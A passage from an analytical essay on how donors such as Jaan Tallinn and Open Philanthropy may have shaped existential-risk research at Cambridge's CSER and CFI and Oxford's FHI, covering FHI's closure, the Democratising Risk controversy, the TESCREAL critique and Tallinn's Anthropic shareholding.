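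Six of the twelve items of supporting evidence are testimonials, several of them from people close to CSER. One is from the president of FLI, and another is from Des Browne, a former defence secretary and vice-chair of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, who praised CSER's work on biosecurity. By 2019 he was spending about a day a week at CSER as a visiting researcher. Such statements have some value, since people who have worked with a centre are often the only ones who know what it did, but nobody asked for statements from people who had ignored CSER's advice.

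The weakest claim is about influence on the Pope. In May 2014 Partha Dasgupta, who chaired CSER's management committee, helped to organise a workshop at the Vatican and urged the Pope to speak about climate change. The workshop led to a report that partly informed the papal encyclical of 2015. Dasgupta may well have had real influence, but CSER had only a part-time manager and no researchers in May 2014, and he had been a leading environmental economist for decades.

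The case does show that CSER's staff had regular access to officials and politicians, which was one of its founders' aims. It also shows that CSER, which had at first relied on Cambridge's reputation, had become useful to the university by helping its philosophers earn marks.

### How FHI closed

FHI had far more money than CSER in these years. In 2018 Open Philanthropy recommended granting it up to about £13.4 million over three years. That was twenty times the Isaac Newton Trust's award to CSER, and more than the Leverhulme Trust was giving CFI and its partners over ten years. Much of the grant was conditional on FHI being able to hire people.

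This condition gave great power to whoever controlled hiring. FHI belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, and the faculty, not Nick Bostrom or his donors, made the final decision on new posts. In its closing statement, FHI said it had faced "increasing administrative headwinds" within the faculty. By FHI's account, the faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024.

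Anders Sandberg gave a fuller account in FHI's final report. He blamed a clash between a small group that liked to move quickly and a faculty with rigid rules and slow decisions. He also admitted that FHI had put too little effort into university politics and into getting on with its colleagues.

An Oxford spokesperson said that the university regularly reviews how best to organise its research and had decided to close FHI after such a review. The university recognised FHI's contribution to a new field and expected researchers elsewhere in Oxford to continue the work, but it did not explain the freeze.

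FHI's account is more informative, but it comes from people who had just lost their institute, and the faculty's side of the dispute is largely missing. A philosophy department could have had legitimate reasons to worry about an institute that was growing fast on short-term money and doing a good deal of work outside philosophy. Neither side said that FHI had run out of donors, though after 2020 the institute was not allowed to look for new ones.

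Some money still reached FHI's researchers. In the second half of 2020 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended a grant of $248,000 to the University of Oxford for FHI's Research Scholars Programme. In the next round it recommended $765,000 for FHI and its Centre for the Governance of AI, all of which went to BERI, a charity in California. The fund does not explain the change. BERI could pay a university group's expenses without going through the university, which would have been useful during a freeze, but it could not give anyone a job at Oxford.

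The governance centre, which had started with help from Elon Musk's grant to FHI and CSER, left FHI and by the second half of 2021 was receiving Tallinn's money as an independent organisation. In 2026, after FHI had closed, Tallinn gave the centre $552,000 and promised up to $274,000 more if it raised money elsewhere.

CSER never had to strain its relations with Cambridge as FHI did with Oxford. It was smaller and grew more slowly, and some of its money came from within the university. Under the Isaac Newton Trust's current rules, an applicant for a large award needs letters of support from the head of the institution and the chair of its school. If similar rules applied in 2018, CSER's directors had to win over senior people in the university before they could apply. As far as is known, Open Philanthropy's large grant to FHI required no comparable support from Oxford, and it may have made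 good relations with the faculty seem less urgent.

Cambridge made CSER part of its new Institute for Technology and Humanity in November 2023, at about the time Oxford's philosophers were deciding not to renew FHI's contracts. Bostrom then founded the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, which is independent of any university. Tallinn gave it $170,000 in 2024 and $60,000 in 2025.

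## The dispute over donors' influence, 2021 to 2026

In December 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer of FHI and Luke Kemp of CSER published a long criticism of their own field. *Democratising Risk* argued that the study of existential risk had developed around one unusual set of values, which also appealed to the people funding it. When the paper came out, Cremer said that some colleagues had tried to stop it because they were afraid of losing donors.

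The dispute is about donors' influence without written conditions, and nobody involved has produced an agreement in which a donor paid for a particular conclusion. A donor can have such influence in three ways.

The simplest way for donors to influence a field is to choose whom to fund. Researchers who already agree with the donor get jobs and the others move to different subjects, without anyone having to change their mind. Showing this would require comparing rejected applications with successful ones and finding that applicants who disagreed with the donor did worse with equally good proposals. Funders rarely publish rejections. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), through which Jaan Tallinn does much of his giving, lists only the successful applicants.

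Applicants may also guess what a donor would like and write that. Testimony about this includes FHI's old complaint about having to "chase academic funding pots" and Open Philanthropy's suspicion that some of Elon Musk's grantees had relabelled existing work. Early drafts would be good evidence, as would a change in someone's papers just before they applied for money, but there would be no record of papers that people decided not to write.

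Finally, people who already have a grant usually want another. If this hope influenced them, their work might become more cautious as the grant neared its end, or critics might lose their funding while their colleagues kept theirs. CFI is a useful comparison because the Leverhulme Trust does not normally fund a centre twice, so CFI had little to gain by pleasing it.

### The case against the "techno-utopian approach"

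Cremer and Kemp criticised what they called the "techno-utopian approach", a combination of three beliefs. Transhumanism is the view that there is value in becoming something more than human, for example through enhanced bodies or digital minds. Total utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one that produces the most total well-being, so a happy person who might exist in a million years counts as much as one alive now. Strong longtermism is the view that, at least in some situations, people ought to choose whatever has the best expected effect on the very distant future.

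Together, these beliefs make almost any present problem look small beside a tiny reduction in existential risk. Cremer and Kemp cite a low estimate that 10^16 people (ten thousand trillion) could still be born if humanity never leaves Earth. Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million would then save ten billion lives in expectation, more than the number of people now alive. Estimates that include space settlement and simulated minds are far larger.

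Cremer and Kemp argued that few people hold the three beliefs, not that the beliefs were false. In one survey, only 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% were men. Cremer and Kemp thought it risky and undemocratic for a field that concerns everybody to depend on such a rare view.

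The critics also thought that the values had influenced the definitions. Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes both extinction and any permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", roughly the most advanced technology that is physically possible. A billion years of fair and peaceful life without major technical progress would therefore count as an existential catastrophe, in the same category as a nuclear war that killed everyone.

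Bostrom's definition counts a permanent halt to developing dangerous technologies as a disaster, although halting is the obvious response if most of the danger comes from new technologies. Cremer and Kemp complained that the field seldom asked how to stop developing the dangerous ones. They pointed to a 2019 paper in which Bostrom discussed worldwide surveillance, with cameras and microphones that every citizen might have to wear. Bostrom had made this conditional on someone inventing a technology that destroys civilisation by default, but Cremer and Kemp feared that a government would remember the surveillance without the condition.

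Their evidence that the approach dominated the field is weaker than it looks. By May 2021, two of Bostrom's papers had 1,046 citations in total, while one of the few papers with an alternative framework had 24. They admitted that their citation comparison was imperfect. Bostrom's papers were published in 2002 and 2013 and the other in 2018, and adjusting for age reduces the ratio from about 44 to 1 to about 5 to 1. The gap is still wide, and most of the field's popular books reflected Bostrom's outlook.

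The paper contains surprisingly little about donors. A footnote lists Musk, Tallinn, the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin, and Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, the couple behind Open Philanthropy. By December 2021 Open Philanthropy alone had given $332 million for work on global catastrophes, pandemics and AI, though not all the AI money concerned existential risk. The list, which is not presented as complete, omits the Templeton World Charity Foundation (TWCF) and the Leverhulme Trust. Their awards to CSER and CFI came to about $19 million. Including them would greatly change the account of funding at Cambridge, though it would make little difference for the field as a whole.

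On whether the money had shaped the ideas, Cremer and Kemp said only that the techno-utopian view "appears to resonate with key funders", citing Holden Karnofsky's essays as an example. This is evidence that funders agreed with the view, but not that they influenced it. Bostrom published two of the founding papers in 2002 and 2003, before FHI existed and before any of these donors had paid for an institute to study the subject, so their money cannot have produced the ideas. The donors may well have decided, however, which ideas had paid staff working on them.

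### What Cremer and Kemp proposed, and what happened to them

The paper's own proposals were mostly about method:

- Researchers should study how people might go extinct separately from the question of how bad that would be.
- They should state their moral and factual assumptions.
- They should borrow from climate science and disaster research, which have better ways of assessing risk.
- The field should recruit people with different backgrounds and beliefs, and put its policy ideas to assemblies of ordinary citizens before taking them to governments.

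The last is the most ambitious and the hardest to judge. Cremer and Kemp cited theoretical work in which diverse groups solve problems better than groups of individually abler people, and climate assemblies that had recommended bold policies. Neither bears closely on questions like whether a learning system will resist being switched off. But an assembly would be good at telling researchers which risks people are willing to accept for the sake of new technology, a question no expert can settle for them.

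In her statement on publication, Cremer went much further on money. She wanted effective altruism to break up its large funding bodies, depend less on technology billionaires, protect whistle-blowers, pay for critical work and give ordinary members some control over grants.

Cremer also said that the paper had gone through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers, about half of whom she and Kemp had chosen expecting them to disagree. Many reviewers were generous and improved the argument, but others accused the pair of bad faith. By her account, some senior scholars denied that any techno-utopian approach existed, then tried to prevent publication, largely because they feared offending funders who shared that approach. They told her privately that people who criticised the movement's leading figures might lose funding from sources such as Open Philanthropy. She said that she and Kemp had lost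 friends, collaborators and mentors over the episode.

Cremer's account is the best available testimony that researchers tried to guess what donors would dislike. It gives only one side, and she named nobody. She also said she did not know whether the researchers' fears were justified, and she reported no threats from funders. But researchers can censor one another without a donor's involvement, and the donor might never learn of it.

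William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, replied on the same page. He said it pained him that people had discouraged the paper and that its authors had worried about funding. He offered to pay for thorough criticism of the movement's ideas, or of the practical conclusions people drew from them, and said he would try to consider any suggestions by the end of January. The offer was gracious and probably sincere, but it left a leading member of the movement to decide which of its critics to fund, which the critics might reasonably have found awkward.

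The disagreement sharpened in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of effective altruism's largest donors. MacAskill said after the collapse that he had been wrong to give some reforms a low priority. Cremer, who posts as CarlaZoeC on the movement's forum, was annoyed that it had taken a collapse for him to say this. She wrote that it would be ridiculous to blame MacAskill alone, but that he could easily have made sure somebody worked on the reforms.

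Cremer and Kemp discussed reforms on the podcast Critiques of EA (2023), whose notes link to a reply titled "The EA community does not own its donors' money". That is plainly true in law, and it makes any plan to hand grant-making to the members difficult, because a donor who dislikes their choices can stop giving. But it does not answer Cremer's complaint that a few rich people decided what the field studied.

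Others in the movement disagreed about whether critics suffered for their criticism. One group complained that deep criticism rarely won funding and that the grant-makers had similar backgrounds and opinions. A defender answered that effective altruism was unusually open to argument, and asked for examples of critics other than Cremer and Kemp who had suffered serious consequences. Both could be right, because the movement could treat critics politely without hiring them.

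Cremer and Kemp (2024) made the point about power more bluntly when they reissued *Democratising Risk* in an anthology. They wrote in the new summary that the approach suits the interests of elites "who are also contributing to existential risk".

### Gebru and Torres on the ideology of AGI

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made a harsher argument in the journal First Monday in 2024. They grouped transhumanism, effective altruism, longtermism and four related movements under the acronym TESCREAL, and argued that this "bundle" explains why so many companies want to build artificial general intelligence.

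*The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary from DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, traces the bundle's values to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. Many transhumanists want to improve on the human species, much as eugenicists wanted to improve the human stock. Gebru and Torres say that transhumanism inherited the eugenicists' prejudices about race, class and disability along with this ambition. They argue that the result is AI that harms marginalised people and concentrates power, and that the companies building it talk about "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to avoid being held to account.

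They also object on engineering grounds. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, her summary of the paper, Jaiswal (2025) explains that they do not believe anyone can safely build a system whose uses nobody has defined. An engineer can test a bridge because its purpose is known. Jaiswal also reports that they count Tallinn among the billionaires who have funded the movements.

Cremer and Kemp call the study of global catastrophes vital and want to improve it. Gebru and Torres fundamentally disagree with them, arguing that the institutes' warnings about superintelligence belong to the same project as the companies' promises, because both treat a godlike machine as what matters.

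Defenders of these movements object that the label lumps together people who disagree, most obviously about whether to build AGI at all. Torres answers this in an article about "effective accelerationists", who want AI to advance as fast as possible. Torres contrasts them with effective altruists but concludes that the two groups' visions of the future are "more or less identical" and that their disagreement is about how to get there.

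That fits some people well, including anyone who regards a permanent halt as a catastrophe, but it fits others badly, because a person can fear that AI will kill their children without having any opinion about digital minds in other galaxies. The history of eugenics also doesn't show whether the danger is real, since people can be right even if their intellectual predecessors were objectionable. The engineering objection is the strongest part of the case, and many AI safety researchers say something close to it themselves.

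Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who introduced the First Monday issue, claimed more broadly that what people can say in mainstream computer science "appears to be constrained by the power, wealth, and ideology" of a few industrialists (quoted in Hendrix 2024, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*). Their claim is about publications in computer science, a field where companies employ many of the researchers, so it applies less directly to a centre of philosophers and volcanologists. But some of the donors who funded the study of AI risk also own parts of the companies developing AI, which gives the critics considerable grounds for concern.

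### Tallinn's shares in DeepMind and Anthropic

Fortune (2020) called Tallinn the technology investor who had arguably done the most about the danger from AI. He had been an early investor in DeepMind. In 2021 he led a $124 million investment round in Anthropic, which makes the Claude models (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Investor Jaan Tallinn Warns AI Could Cause Human Extinction Within Years*). His own share of the $124 million is not public. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had taken part in Tallinn's call with Karnofsky ten years before the round.

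Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) gives an offer price of $83 and a first-day closing price of $97.17. Faisal reports that Tallinn's stake is worth about $18 billion but does not say who calculated the figure or at what share price, and Tallinn has not confirmed it. If the figure is roughly right, Tallinn owns about 1% of the company.

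A holding worth $18 billion at that closing price would have gained about $2.6 billion in one day. His known gifts to CSER, including those to the programme it shares with CFI, total less than $700,000.

Tallinn has usually explained his investments as a way to get safety concerns heard inside the companies. Moskovitz, another early investor in Anthropic, gives the same reason. *The New York Times*, quoted at length in Jacobine's *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (2026), reported that Moskovitz helped start the company and sat in on its board without a vote. He told the paper that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety". He has also written that Anthropic, and AI generally, is advancing too fast for society to control.

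The argument for investing is that somebody was going to fund these companies, and it might as well be people who would worry. This is plausible when a small company is choosing its first backers, but less so once it can raise more than $80 billion from the public, because an early investor with 1% then has very little say. The argument against is that the money strengthened the companies and sped up the race between them. Neither man's unease proves that he was wrong to invest, but both say they do not consider the companies' current pace safe. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes an acrimonious split between Anthropic and the safety movement that helped to create it.

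Tallinn's public position has been fairly consistent. In March 2023 he signed FLI's open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of more powerful systems for at least six months, and the SFF's list for 2026 includes campaigns to pause AI development. On 5 December 2026 he told the BBC that he expects "extinction in the next few years" if people lose control of AI. *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training* (Dina, 2026) reports that he wants training halted because AI now helps to build more AI and "that process needs to stop". He also welcomed the Trump administration's decision to block the public release of one of Anthropic's most advanced models.

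On balance, Tallinn, who holds shares in Anthropic, is arguing against his own financial interest. The stock market values the company at more than a trillion dollars, presumably because investors expect much better models to come, and a halt to training would probably wipe out a large part of that value. The BBC mentioned that some people dismiss calls for rules from within the industry as a way for the biggest developers to keep their lead. A freeze could help Anthropic in this way, because Tallinn's version would let companies go on selling their existing models, and Anthropic's are among the best. Competitors who might have caught up would then be held back.

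The conflict of interest is more serious for the people Tallinn funds. If he gave away 1% of an $18 billion holding, that would be $180 million, more than nine times what he was expected to give through the SFF's 2024 round. Groups hoping for a share of that money would depend partly on Anthropic's share price. A researcher at one of these groups would have a reason to hesitate before recommending strict limits on Anthropic, even if Tallinn would welcome the recommendation. The sensible remedy is to disclose the conflict in every paper he funds about AI companies.

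In 2011 Tallinn lent his reputation as a programmer to an academic subject, and by 2026 Cambridge's name was helping him too. The Brussels Times' *Skype co-founder fears human extinction due to AI* (2026) introduced him as a co-founder of Skype and CSER, and the introduction did not mention that he owned part of Anthropic.

### The charge tested on Cambridge

If donors' opinions shaped research, CSER and CFI should have leaned towards their funders' views. The table shows roughly what happened. Both centres had a mix of funders, so no row isolates one donor's influence.

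| Funder | What the funder cared about | What the researchers mostly studied | Work that went against the funder's outlook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tallinn, at CSER | Extinction caused by AI | Many large risks, with AI as one of them | *Democratising Risk*, and criticism of how the field estimates risks |
| TWCF, at CSER | Science and spiritual questions, though it classed this grant elsewhere | Engineered disease, volcanoes, food supply, expert judgement | None aimed at TWCF, but the research was secular |
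| Leverhulme Trust, at CFI | Original research on any topic | Animal and machine minds, fairness, stories about AI, some long-term policy | Hard to imagine, as the trust has no stated view of AI |

Tallinn's hope that CSER would lead people from other risks to AI had the least effect, and in about 2020 some of the centre's researchers were still studying volcanoes. CSER's papers do not support the charge that Templeton money favours religion. CFI had the most freedom and moved furthest from its original long-term question, towards its staff's interests. In each case, the people a centre hired seem to explain its research better than its donors' opinions do.

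Public positions varied too. Tallinn wants AI training to stop. CSER's best-known report on AI, written with FHI and others, recommended more caution about publishing risky results, among other measures. When it opened, CFI promised to study AI's benefits as well as its risks.

Researchers at CSER criticised their own field's habits in *Democratising Risk* and elsewhere. Simon Beard and two co-authors reviewed the methods used to estimate the probability of human extinction. *An analysis and evaluation of methods currently used to quantify the likelihood of existential hazards* concluded that the existential risk community often repeats claims based on poor uses of these methods when better ones exist. Tallinn had based his case for giving in 2011 on his own rough estimate of a probability.

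Shahar Avin and colleagues, including Martin Rees and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, proposed classifying catastrophes by the vital system under threat, how the damage spreads and why people fail to prevent it. Cremer and Kemp cite this as one of the few alternatives to Bostrom's framework. So one of the rare exceptions to the outlook that critics associate with technology donors came from the centre that Tallinn and Rees co-founded.

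The 2024 anthology is perhaps the best single piece of evidence that people at CSER were willing to appear beside their severest critics. It opens with a history of the field by Beard and Torres, published the same year that Torres and Gebru published their attack. *Democratising Risk* comes next, followed by the paper by Avin and colleagues.

Donors did not obviously punish CSER after December 2021. FLI, Tallinn and Open Philanthropy all later gave money to the centre, its researchers or the AI programme it shares with CFI. Open Philanthropy was the funder Cremer's colleagues had feared displeasing. These gifts are strong evidence against the idea that criticism had made donors unwilling to support the centre.

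But two of those three grants were for work on AI, and the third helped to pay for a director. None was for the kind of criticism Kemp had written, though it is not known whether anybody asked for such a grant. In the first half of 2021, before the paper appeared, Tallinn had given David Krueger's AI safety group in Cambridge more than five times what the SFF recommended for CSER. He seems to have chosen the research he preferred from what was on offer. He spent most of his money elsewhere, but left CSER free to study other subjects, such as volcanoes.

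The critical papers are also limited in what they can prove. Cremer, Kemp, Beard and Avin all think that existential risk deserves serious study. Nobody at CSER seems to have published a paper arguing that the subject is a waste of time and the centre should close. That may be because the subject is worth studying, but people who think it is a waste of time do not apply for jobs there, and academic freedom for the staff would not correct for that.

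### Why a few centres cannot settle it

Nobody appears to have measured how donors' money changed these institutes' research. Open Philanthropy came closest in its 2017 review of the FLI competition. It counted the winners' papers but did not follow the losing applicants, so it could not tell how many of the papers would have been written anyway.

Comparing the institutes with each other would not help much. Suppose technology donors fund two institutes, charitable trusts fund two others, and someone ranks all four by the share of their papers about superintelligence. The two with technology donors would come top one time in six by chance alone, because there are six ways to pick two institutes out of four. Researchers commonly require a result that chance would produce no more than one time in twenty, and four institutes cannot meet that standard however strong the effect is. Six institutes,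 three of each kind, could just meet it, but only if all three with technology donors ranked above the other three.

Even if a larger sample showed a close match between donors' views and institutes' papers, it would not show whether the money changed the research or the donors looked for people who were going to do that research anyway. Tallinn, for example, helped to found CSER because he already believed in its subject. Universities need stronger protection for their staff if money changes what people write, and a wider range of donors if donors pick people they agree with.

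The FLI competition offered a chance to separate the two. About eight of its 37 winning projects had been below the cut-off until Open Philanthropy added money. They were presumably similar in quality to the next eight on the list, which got nothing. Someone could compare what the sixteen lead researchers published in the five years before and after the competition. If the funded eight moved towards AI safety and the others did not, the grants would be the likely cause.

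Sixteen people is still a small number, and the comparison would leave out anyone who read the call for proposals and decided not to apply. FLI would also have to release the names of rejected applicants, who might not want that.
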